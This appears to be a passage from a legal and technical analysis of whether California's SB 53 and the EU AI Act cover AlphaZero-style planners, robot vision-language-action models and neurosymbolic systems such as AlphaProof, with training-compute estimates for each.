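Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and k is 1. A move with Q = 0.2 and P = 0.5 that the search has tried 60 times scores 0.28. A move with Q = 0.1 and P = 0.3 that it has tried only 10 times scores 0.37, so the search tries the second move next.

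Training repeats a loop:

1. The network starts with random parameters, so the first games are nonsense.
2. The program plays both sides, running 800 simulations before each move. It chooses moves in proportion to how often the search tried them.
3. The rules of the game determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖². The first term is large when the value v predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the policy p differs from π, the share of the search that each move received. The third discourages very large parameters θ.
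5. The updated network plays the next games.

The search usually finds better moves than the policy's first guess. The policy improves by learning to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger. After four hours of training, the chess version was outplaying Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, though it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

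Silver and colleagues call the algorithm general-purpose, and they used nearly the same settings for all three games, but they trained a separate network for each one. The 4,672 entries in the chess network's policy describe ways to move a piece on a chessboard, so that network cannot output a Go move. The frontier AI laws apply to models, and each of these models is narrow even though the algorithm is general.

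### From board games to general agents

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game so that its search can work out what each move leads to. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, doesn't need them because it learns a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of each action, and searches through those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned dozens of Atari video games, though it had to be trained separately for each. In 2021, DeepMind's XLand project trained single agents on hundreds of thousands of computer-generated games in a simulated 3D world, and the agents could then play some games they had never encountered.

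David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is running out of useful human data and will come to learn mostly from "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment". They admit that agents like AlphaZero never moved beyond simulations with one clear goal to the open-ended problems of the real world. They propose letting agents act in the world over long periods and rewarding them for measurable outcomes, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

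Investors are now funding attempts to build a general agent that learns without human text, though such an agent is still only an ambition. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. By September it was valued at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*). It will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that needs no pre-training and imitates nobody. Sutton has co-founded a company with similar aims, Oak Lab.

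### Counting AlphaZero's operations

DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks, to play the games. It used another 64 second-generation TPUs to update the network. The chess run took nine hours, or 32,400 seconds. Silver and colleagues do not give the chips' speeds, but Google's published peaks are 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second for the first generation and 4.5 × 10^13 for a single second-generation chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%. At 40%, the hardware formula gives:

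| Work | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the network | 64 × 32,400 × (4.5 × 10^13) × 0.4 | 3.7 × 10^19 |
| Self-play | 5,000 × 32,400 × (9.2 × 10^13) × 0.4 | 6.0 × 10^21 |

Google also used "TPU" for a board holding four second-generation chips. If the 64 units were boards, the updates took 1.5 × 10^20 operations. Self-play therefore took between 40 and 160 times as many operations as the updates.

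The self-play figure assumes that the chips were busy for the full nine hours, which other numbers in the paper support. A move took 40 milliseconds, so if each chip handled one move at a time, 5,000 chips would have played about 4 billion moves in nine hours. Over 44 million training games, that is about 92 moves per game, counting both sides, which is a normal length for chess.

Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP and 5,064 chips. It doesn't show how it calculated the FLOP figure, which falls within the range for updates alone. The 5,000 self-play chips would have performed that many operations in about ten minutes, so Epoch almost certainly included them in the chip count but left their operations out of the FLOP figure.

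The EU's narrow count, used for the 10^23 threshold, would also include only the updates. Its cumulative count, used for the 10^25 threshold, would add self-play as private synthetic data. California's total includes "computing for the original training run". Self-play and updates happen in the same run and neither can continue without the other, so it's hard to see how a developer could leave self-play out.

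The type of arithmetic also matters. AlphaZero's self-play ran on first-generation TPUs, which multiply 8-bit integers, and the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. On a literal reading, self-play adds nothing to AlphaZero's European total, while California's total includes all of it. A developer today could deliberately get the same result by running self-play in integers and only the updates in floating point, without having to invent a way to train with integers.

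One of the EU's exclusions is also hard to apply to AlphaZero. The European Commission lets providers omit the compute used to train auxiliary models such as value functions, "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". In AlphaZero they do coincide, because one network outputs both the policy and the value. A provider could therefore claim that some or all of the network's updates trained a value function, and that the compute used for them does not count.

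That reading is weak. Under the same guidelines, providers should include any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and the compute for every AlphaZero update does. It also can't be sensibly divided between the two outputs, since most of the arithmetic takes place in layers that serve both. Nor is the value function really auxiliary, because AlphaZero uses its value output in every search it runs, whereas developers of language models usually discard the value function after training. The argument matters most near the 10^23 threshold. In a cumulative count that includes self-play, the updates would be less than 3% of AlphaZero's total.

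### Three planners, four tests

The first system to test is the real chess version of AlphaZero. The second is a hypothetical chess-only planner that works the same way but trains with 2 × 10^26 operations, including those used for self-play.

The third, also hypothetical, is a general planner that uses the same amount of compute. Its developer trains one network by trial and error in 5,000 simulators, including warehouses, chemical plants, power grids and computer networks. The planner takes in readings and produces actions. It performs competently in nearly all the simulators, and in many new ones after a little more training, but it cannot read, write, speak or draw. The developer sells it in California and Europe to companies that build it into their own products.

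| System | California formula | EU general-purpose | EU systemic-risk | Compute-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 6 × 10^21 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chess-only planner, 2 × 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| General planner, 2 × 10^26 | Unclear | Probably covered, by exception | Covered by presumption, if general-purpose | Covered |

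The real AlphaZero is an easy case. Its training compute was about 1/17,000 of California's threshold, and it only plays board games, which is harmless.

The chess-only planner is just as harmless, because it can only evaluate chess positions and cannot help anyone make a weapon or break into a computer. The compute-only formula covers it anyway, but the California formula does not, because the planner's developer did not design it for generality and could not adapt it to much besides chess.

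The EU result follows almost directly from a European Commission example of a model trained specifically for chess or video games with 10^24 FLOP. The model is over the 10^23 threshold but produces no language, images or video, so it fails the indicative criterion, and its narrow range of tasks "confirms" that it is not a general-purpose model. The guidelines use the narrow count here, which leaves out self-play. If the Commission's chess model had AlphaZero's ratio of self-play to updates, its full total would be between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is closer to the hypothetical planner's scale than the 10^24 figure suggests. The planner is 20 times over the systemic-risk threshold, but this does not change the result, because that presumption applies only to models that are already general-purpose.

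The interim compute rule was over-inclusive by Executive Order 14110's own standard. The order's reporting rule was meant for "dual-use foundation models". Its longer definition of that term, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes in full, requires training on "broad data", applicability across many contexts, and strong performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. The chess planner meets none of these requirements. A defender of the compute-only formula could still argue that governments should want to know when a company has scaled up self-play this far, since its next model might not play chess, and that filing a report is a small burden in return for that warning.

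The same simple rule covers the general planner without any argument about what the rule's words mean. Whether the planner should be covered depends on the gap between simulation and reality that Silver and Sutton describe. If what it learned in simulated computer networks carries over to real ones, it could carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the harms on California's list. No law needs to cover it if its skills work only in simulation, but a company selling it to run warehouses and power grids must believe that at least some of them work in the real world.

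### Is experience a "broad data set"?

Under the California formula, the general planner passes the compute threshold and is clearly an AI model. The statute defines a model by its ability to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", as National Law Review quotes it, which describes a planner at least as well as a chatbot. Coverage depends mostly on whether the planner was "trained on a broad data set".

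The developer's lawyers could argue that there was no data set. People normally use the term for a collection that exists before training begins, like the human games that AlphaGo was trained on. The planner learned in simulators, which are computer programs, and its experiences did not exist until it acted. Calling the simulators the data set would be odd, since it would make the rules of chess AlphaZero's data set. The executive order's phrase, "broad data", fits a stream of experience better than "data set" does.

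The statute's compute rule gives this argument some support. According to the California Department of Technology, the compute total includes reinforcement learning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". The legislature seems to have pictured a model that first learns from a broad collection of data and then improves through practice, whereas the general planner learns only through practice.

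But the argument makes coverage depend on when the data was created. AlphaZero's training took 700,000 updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions from its own games, and the arithmetic would have been the same if the positions had come from human games. Suppose DeepMind had saved all 44 million games and trained a second network on them. The second network would clearly have had a data set, so it would be strange to say that the first, which learned from the same games, did not. Researchers also use "data" this way. Silver and Sutton describe experience as "a new source of data".

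The experience must also be *broad*. Quantity alone can't be enough, because AlphaZero's billions of chess positions covered only chess. If breadth means variety, 5,000 simulators of factories, grids and networks seem to qualify. The developer could reply that its own programmers wrote every simulator, so the planner's experience is limited to what they thought to include. The "big world hypothesis" of Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed would support this argument. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes it as the view that the world is massively more complex than any simulator. But data can be broad without matching the world's complexity. The internet is also less complex than the world, and nobody doubts that a large part of it is a broad data set.

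The other two conditions cause less trouble. People accept that a language model's output is general, even though it is only text, because text serves so many purposes. The same reasoning should apply to actions that can run a warehouse or a power grid. Building 5,000 different simulators shows that the developer intended the planner to be general, though it might say that it designed the planner only to maximise a reward, which is a single number. Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis that pursuing one reward well enough in a complex environment could produce broad intelligence. The planner is also adaptable, since customers have already put it to many uses.

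The better reading is that California's definition covers the general planner. That reading requires a court to accept that experience can be a data set and that variety makes it broad, and a developer who rejected either step would have a respectable argument for publishing nothing. The California Legislature doesn't seem to have left this gap deliberately. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), it warned that future foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk even though the law doesn't cover them. The findings don't address a frontier system that might not be a foundation model at all.

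### The European exception

In Europe, the general planner fails the Commission's indicative criterion, regardless of its compute, because it produces no language, images or video. The criterion reflects the Commission's view that language gives models an unmatched range of abilities, including reasoning. Silver and Sutton, however, think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to discover more efficient ones. If they are right, the criterion is least reliable for the kind of system they want to build.

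The planner's provider could also rely on the chess example, in which "playing chess or video games" counts as a narrow set of tasks. The network interacts with a simulated power grid much as it would with a video game. It receives readings, chooses actions and gets a score, so the provider could describe 5,000 simulators as 5,000 video games.

The best reply is the exception in the European Commission's guidelines for models that miss the criterion but are still general and competent. The general planner is both. Article 3 of the AI Act uses the same test and does not mention language. The chess example is consistent with this reading because it concerns a model trained *specifically* for games and relies on the model's narrowness to confirm that it isn't covered. The planner's range of tasks supports the opposite result, since running a chemical plant and defending a computer network are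 distinct tasks even if the software used to train the planner on them looks like a game.

The provider might then argue that the network alone is not competent, because much of its skill comes from the search run around it, and the search is part of the system rather than the model. This argument would be stronger if customers bought the network without the search.

Covering the planner would serve the main purpose of the general-purpose category, because companies that build on the planner need to know what it can and cannot do. The copyright duties would have little effect, since the planner did not learn from anyone's books or pictures.

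In practice, a commercial planner may soon generate language. Customers have to tell it what they want, and in one of Silver and Sutton's examples a health assistant predicts its future dialogue with the user. *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another investor in Ineffable Intelligence, predicts that the company's system will rediscover language. A planner that generated language would meet the Commission's criterion without needing the exception. California's data-set question would remain, because it concerns how the model learned rather than what it produces.

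A general-purpose planner is presumed to pose systemic risk if enough of its compute was in floating point to exceed the threshold. The provider could object that a model with no language would score zero on most of the tests used to compare leading models, and so cannot match the "most advanced" ones. The Commission would weigh the test results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and the objection would succeed only if it "manifestly" called the presumption into question. Even if the provider won, the Commission could still designate the planner on the ground that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission could not do this if the planner were not a general-purpose model.

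## Would a robot's AI be covered?

Robot developers have mostly taken the opposite approach to AlphaZero's, starting with a model that has already learned from text and pictures on the web and then training it to move. The web training largely settles whether the model learned from a "broad data set". Its output is a harder problem, because a robot's AI produces motor commands and the European Commission's indicative criterion mentions only language, images and video.

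### How a language model learns to move

A *vision-language model* takes in pictures and text and outputs text. Developers turn one into a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, by training it further on recordings of robots until it outputs motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. About 4 billion of the model's roughly 5 billion parameters come from Gemma 3, a small vision-language model made by Google, and 860 million belong to an *action expert*, a second network that produces the movements.

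The robot repeats four steps as it works:

1. The model takes in images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "peel vegetables".
2. The part that came from Gemma converts these into internal numbers that represent the scene and the task.
3. The action expert starts with 50 random actions and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a sensible movement.
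4. The robot performs the first 15 or 25 actions, which takes most of the company's robots half a second or less, and the model looks again.

The third step depends on a training method called *flow matching*. The computer takes a recorded movement A and random noise ε and blends them into (1 − τ)ε + τA, where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the movement.

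Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on demonstrations by many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, videos of people doing chores, and web data that included plain text. The training data also included recordings of earlier models' attempts, many of them failures. To keep π0.7 from copying the failures, staff labelled recordings with a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. The model made espresso, folded laundry and peeled vegetables without extra training for each job. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never done laundry in the training data.

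In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google system that splits the work between two models. A reasoning model talks to people and plans the steps, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the robot, which can be a whole humanoid. A smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new body, typically with fewer than 200 examples. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, already lists a newer Google robotics model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November.

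Most VLAs have small bases. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, for example, uses one with 2 billion parameters. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether a larger base would help by attaching the same kind of action network to models of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters and training only that network. When objects or surroundings in simulated tasks were altered, the policy with the largest base succeeded 45.1% of the time, and no other policy exceeded 31.3%. On a real robot, it plugged in a charger in nine of ten attempts, compared with four of ten for a policy with a 2-billion-parameter base. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the largest base also did best in simulation, so robot firms have a reason to build on the largest models they can get.

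Some developers skip the robot training. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes Google's general model Gemini 2.0 controlling robots by writing code, with no fine-tuning on robot actions. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a simulated-housework contest, used an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks, which had solved some tasks that the entrants' own VLA could not. These cases are legally easy because a model that controls a robot by writing text or code is still a language model, and the definitions treat it as one.

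Most VLAs are built on small models, which keeps them far below the American thresholds. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on about 4 trillion tokens. The formula for dense models puts its training compute at 6 × (4 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the EU's general-purpose threshold and about a thousandth of California's. A 5-billion-parameter model would need more than 3 quadrillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A robot's AI will probably reach it only if it is built on a much larger model.

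### Video models that help train robots

Robot developers increasingly use world models that output predictions as pictures or video. Physical Intelligence adapted a 14-billion-parameter image generator for this purpose. It takes the current camera views and an instruction such as "open the fridge door" and produces pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. π0.7 can then use these pictures as goals. They show details that are hard to put into words, such as how to grip the handle. The company also used generated pictures in training.

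Video models can also supply training data. The model generates a clip of a robot doing a chore, and a second network infers the motor commands that would have led from each frame to the next. Developers can then train a robot on the clip and the commands as if a person had demonstrated the chore. Yu and colleagues cite several projects that use generated video in these ways.

Suppose a firm uses 10^24 FLOP to train a world model that makes videos from written instructions. It then uses another 10^24 FLOP to train a robot *policy*, the model that chooses the robot's actions, on those videos. The world model meets the Commission's criterion because it turns text into video. The policy does not meet the criterion if it produces only motor commands, even though it controls the robot.

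The European Commission included video because it "enables flexible content generation" that suits many tasks. Motor commands are at least as flexible, since a capable robot can use them to cook, clean or assemble a machine. The Commission's examples of models outside the category include one that simulates "weather patterns or physical systems" and cannot generate video from text. Two models of the same physical process could therefore get different results under the criterion because one produces pictures and the other measurements.

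The firm could argue that its world model is too narrow to be covered, since it only makes videos of robots doing chores. The firm would have more trouble arguing that it never put the model on the market. Under the guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally still counts as placed on the market if that use is essential to something the company supplies to others. Training the robots it sells could well be such a use.

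### Are motor commands general?

As with the general planner's actions, the better test of a motor command's breadth is how many purposes it serves, and commands that can make a robot fold a shirt or make coffee pass. A lawyer for a robot firm could argue that motor commands are about the narrowest output possible, because the model produces a short list of joint positions whatever the instruction. But a language model also produces lists of numbers, each of which stands for a token.

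California's statute supports this reading. Its definition of an AI model includes outputs that affect physical environments. It also requires developers to publish the "modalities of output supported by the frontier model" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, 2025), which suggests that the legislature was not thinking only of text. Developers would struggle to deny that they designed for generality, since Ai and colleagues call their model a "generalist". Google's ability to adapt a VLA to a new body with so few examples is good evidence of the third condition, adaptability.

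In Europe, a policy that does not meet the criterion can still qualify as an exception, but only if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The competence requirement is a serious obstacle for today's robots. Even with its largest base, the policy that Yu and colleagues built succeeded in only 54.9% of attempts in unfamiliar simulated kitchens. California's definition has no such requirement, so a clumsy general-purpose robot could meet its three conditions but fail the European test.

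Whether a model meets the criterion may also depend on a part that the robot doesn't use. Physical Intelligence kept text in π0.7's training data, so the part that came from Gemma can probably still write, and a provider could hardly claim that the model is unable to generate language. Yu and colleagues take the numbers they need from halfway through their base model, so the second half, which writes text, never runs. A firm could delete that half without changing how the robot works, but the model would then have none of the outputs on the Commission's list.

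The table applies the four tests to π0.7 and three hypothetical models. The first is the world model described above. The second is a general robot policy whose developer trained the whole model itself, starting with text and pictures, and then removed the part that generates text. It works competently in homes, factories and laboratories, and robot makers in California and Europe buy it. The third is a model that only drives cars.

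| Model and training compute (FLOP) | California formula | EU general-purpose | EU systemic-risk | Compute-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, roughly 10^23 | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
| Video world model, 10^24 | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered, unless designated | Not covered |
| General robot policy, 2 × 10^26 | Probably covered | Probably covered, by exception | Covered by presumption, if general-purpose | Covered |
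| Driving-only model, 2 × 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The case for coverage in California is stronger for the general robot policy than for the general planner that learned only in simulators, because the robot policy's data set was clearly broad.

### Building on another company's model

In the table, one developer does all the training. Many robot firms will instead license a large model and add the robot training themselves. For example, the licensed model might have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the robot training might take another 3 × 10^24.

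In the EU, the company that made the base model is its provider. It has the duties for a systemic-risk model unless it successfully contests the model's systemic-risk status. The robot firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The base model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The robot training used less than half of that, so under this test the robot firm has no duties as a model provider.

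If a firm does not know the base model's compute and cannot estimate it, a substitute threshold applies. For a base model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This firm's compute falls just below that. If it had used 4 × 10^24, it would have become a provider only if it could not find out the base model's compute.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionately more compute. This is sensible when the extra training only adds to what the model already does. But after a fairly small amount of robot training, a model that could only write can pick up a knife. The Commission could argue that this is a significant change in capabilities, since the one-third rule is only indicative and the underlying test does not mention compute. Even so, a firm whose modification used 15% of the base model's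 compute has good reason to rely on the rule, and the Commission expects few modifications to exceed it at present. If the firm leaves the base model unchanged and trains only an action network, as Yu and colleagues did, its share will probably be smaller still.

When a robot firm licenses a model from outside Europe, the contract can determine who counts as the model's provider. If the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the firm sells robots there anyway, the Commission treats the firm as the provider, however little training it added.

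California's law covers nobody in this example, since the total is only 2.3 × 10^25 operations. If the base model had instead taken 2 × 10^26, the robot model's total would be 2.03 × 10^26, because the statute counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. The robot model would then be a frontier model if a court accepted that its output is general.

The robot firm is probably not a frontier developer, though. The statute defines one as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The firm itself used 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3% of the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that the firm should inherit the original run's compute because the statute counts that run toward the total, but the plain meaning of "the person has used" weighs against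 this. California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have covered the robot model as a separate fine-tuned model either, because the bill's fine-tuning threshold was ten times what the firm used.

The base model's developer remains a frontier developer. Under the statute, letting others modify the model or combine it with other software counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. If loss of control of a frontier model injures someone, that is a critical safety incident, which a frontier developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. But the developer may know little about the robots. The robot firm would probably discover the incident first, and this law doesn't require the firm to tell anyone.

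If Google built the same robot model on its own base, all the compute would be Google's. Google would have to publish a transparency report for the robot model, as either a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A start-up could sell a robot with the same abilities and publish nothing, which is a strange result for a law about what models can do.

### Which robots are dangerous enough?

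California's list of catastrophic harms includes conduct by an AI without human supervision that would be murder or assault if a person did it. A robot can physically assault someone, which a chatbot can hardly do. A robot with laboratory skills could also carry out physical steps in making a biological weapon that a chatbot could only describe.

Today's robots are a long way from posing such a threat. Parada acknowledges that Google's robots need to move faster, and a task like peeling a cucumber endangers no one. Leaving out π0.7 is therefore not a failure by California's standard.

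A general policy at frontier scale would be different, mainly because many robots could run it. One robot is unlikely to kill more than 50 people, but thousands of robots with the same parameters would share the same faults, and a single bad update could reach them all. A court would have to decide whether simultaneous attacks in many places are a "single incident". Their common cause and timing would be good grounds for treating them as one. If a hacker gave the orders, the provision on unsupervised conduct might not apply, because a human would be directing the robots.

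The driving-only model shows the opposite problem. Its output is limited to steering, braking and accelerating, and it would still only drive if it were adapted from taxis to lorries. The California formula and the European general-purpose test exclude it for much the same reasons that they exclude the chess-only planner. The compute-only formula covers both models.

Unlike the chess planner, a driving model can kill people, but mostly in ways that California's law does not address. Murder requires malice, meaning an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life. A fatal driving error would usually be manslaughter at most, which is not on the statute's list. Even a faulty update that made a thousand cars crash at once would be hard to fit within the statute, unless the cars had also evaded human control. The compute-only formula is therefore over-inclusive here by the statute's own standard.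 Vehicle-safety law is a more natural place to deal with crashes.

### What product law covers

Robot makers could likewise argue that frontier AI laws need not cover robots because laws on dangerous machines already exist. The most developed of these is the EU's Machinery Regulation (on EUR-Lex), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It will require manufacturers to assess each machine's hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, protect its safety-critical software from tampering, and ensure that a command to stop always works.

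The regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a "defined task and movement space". Software that performs a safety function must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer keeps the record for a year. Intertek (2025), a certification firm, notes that the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The phrase may cover only robots that keep learning in use, or it may also cover those whose training ended before sale. Most deployed systems no longer learn after sale, so these rules might not apply to a typical VLA.

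The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were supposed to fill some of this gap. They require risk management, good training data, human oversight, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents, and they would have applied directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Digital Omnibus, also on EUR-Lex, changed this in July 2026 to avoid overlap between the two laws. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, is more cautious and says that how well the change works will depend on what the Commission writes. If the Commission uses all the time it has, robots will be on sale under the Machinery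 Regulation for about 18 months before the AI requirements apply.

Even a complete set of product rules would leave several risks for the frontier AI laws to cover. A manufacturer assesses its own machine before selling it, but not a model that a developer is still training or uses only internally. California's duties, by contrast, begin when a frontier training run starts. Machinery law also does not directly address the theft of a model's parameters. If twenty manufacturers put the same model into their robots, each can certify its own product without anyone examining what happens if the model fails in all of them at once.

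Rules about a defined task are also hard to apply to a general-purpose robot. A manufacturer can specify the movements of a welding arm, but a household humanoid is sold on its ability to do new things when its owner asks. "Housework" might count as a defined task, but it would restrict the robot very little.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models could cover the shared model. The Omnibus limits which parts of the Act apply to high-risk AI *systems* in machinery, but it leaves in place the duties for general-purpose *models*, which continue when a company builds the model into a product. Those duties apply only if the model counts as general-purpose, and a model that outputs nothing but motor commands can qualify only as an exception.

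## Would a neurosymbolic system be covered?

Planners and robot policies may not be broad or general enough to be covered, but they are clearly trained models. It is unclear whether a *neurosymbolic* system is one. Such a system combines a learned network with software that follows explicit rules, such as a logic engine, a proof checker or a program that tests other programs. The network produces a guess, and the rule-based software either works out what follows from it or rejects it. Most of the computation may happen outside the network, but the legal thresholds count only the computation used to *train* a *model*.

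### A network that suggests proof steps

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics competition for school students. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe how it works:

1. A person, or Google's Gemini model, translates the problem into a small formal language for points, lines, circles and angles.
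2. A symbolic engine applies a fixed set of deduction rules to the given facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears.
3. If the goal is not among the results, a language model suggests an extra point, such as a new intersection of a line and a circle.
4. The engine runs again with the new point. Many branches of the search run at once and share the facts they prove.

The engine alone solved 16 of 50 problems from the 2000 to 2024 competitions. With the language models it solved 42, slightly more than an average gold medallist. The engine also produced the training data by drawing random diagrams, deducing everything it could about them, and tracing each fact back to the premises that proved it. This gave about 300 million theorems without using any human-written problems.

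AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers other branches of mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is built around Lean, a *proof assistant* in which people write proofs as code and a small trusted program checks them. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network takes in the current state of a proof, suggests possible next steps, called *tactics*, and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero's tries the suggestions, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. When a search finds a proof or a disproof, the network trains on it.

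At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, though each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days.

Hubert and colleagues report their computing in TPU-days, mostly on Google's v6e chips, which have a published peak of about 9.2 × 10^14 operations per second. The estimates below assume that all the computing used those chips, at the same 40% utilisation as for AlphaZero. The pretraining estimate is instead based on the number of tokens, and assumes that the two halves of the network are the same size.

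| Work | TPU-days | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on code and mathematical text | Not given | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Translating a million problems into 80 million Lean statements | 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Searching for proofs and learning from them | 80,000 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Further training on one hard problem, at most | 500 | 1.6 × 10^22 |

Ordinary pretraining was therefore a small part of the total. AlphaProof had used about 6 × 10^24 operations before it attempted any competition problem. That is more than half of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, for a small network that can only prove theorems. Lean runs on CPUs, so these figures exclude its computation.

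### A search that writes programs

AlphaEvolve looks for better computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop:

1. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function, which runs a program and grades the result.
2. A Gemini model receives some earlier programs with their scores and suggests a change to the code.
3. The computer runs the changed program and scores it.
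4. The program and its score go into a database, from which the next prompts draw.

The loop improves only the collection of programs and doesn't change Gemini's parameters. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. Google now uses it routinely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), one circuit it proposed is built into the next generation of TPUs, and a logistics company used it to improve its routes by 10.4%.

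Most of the computation goes into running the candidates. Novikov and colleagues say that thousands of calls to the language model are enough, and that using about 100 compute-hours to test a single program is feasible. If those were hours on an H100 chip at half its peak speed, testing 5,000 programs would take about 9 × 10^23 operations. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain why running the candidates takes so much more computation than calling the language model. They usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that were themselves searches, so one slow call to the language model could start a search that tried millions of candidates with little computation for each. On one of the simpler problems, the language model cost them a few dollars.

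AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve both search for something a computer can check. AlphaProof's search is part of its training, by the same reasoning that applied to AlphaZero's self-play, because its successes change its network. AlphaEvolve's search is hard to call training in the ordinary sense, however much computing it uses, because its successes leave its network unchanged.

### Is the whole thing a model?

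The EU's AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but never "AI model". Its preamble treats models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. On that view, AlphaProof's network is the model, while Lean and the search belong to the system around it. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use "model" broadly, but for a different purpose. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that added a search afterwards might be developing the same model further or building a system on top of it, and the guidelines give no example of either.

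California's text favours treating AlphaProof as a whole, rather than only its network, as the model. The statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, calls an AI model a "system", and that word fits the whole at least as well as it fits the network. A court that adopted this reading would still have to decide what "trained" means for a system when most of its parts are never trained. The definitions section of the Illinois bill lacks that wording, so it gives less support for treating the whole as a model.

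### Does a rule engine "infer"?

Both laws require inference. Recital 12 of the AI Act, the paragraph of the preamble that explains the definition of an AI system, counts among AI techniques those that "infer from encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved". This suggests that a symbolic engine could qualify, although it only applies rules that people wrote and the same recital says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

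The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) mostly support covering neurosymbolic systems. They list deductive engines, expert systems, and search and optimisation methods as AI techniques, and give early medical expert systems as an example. They also describe their view as consistent with an international standard that defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". That definition fairly describes AlphaGeometry 2's engine, which derives facts about a diagram that nobody wrote into it.

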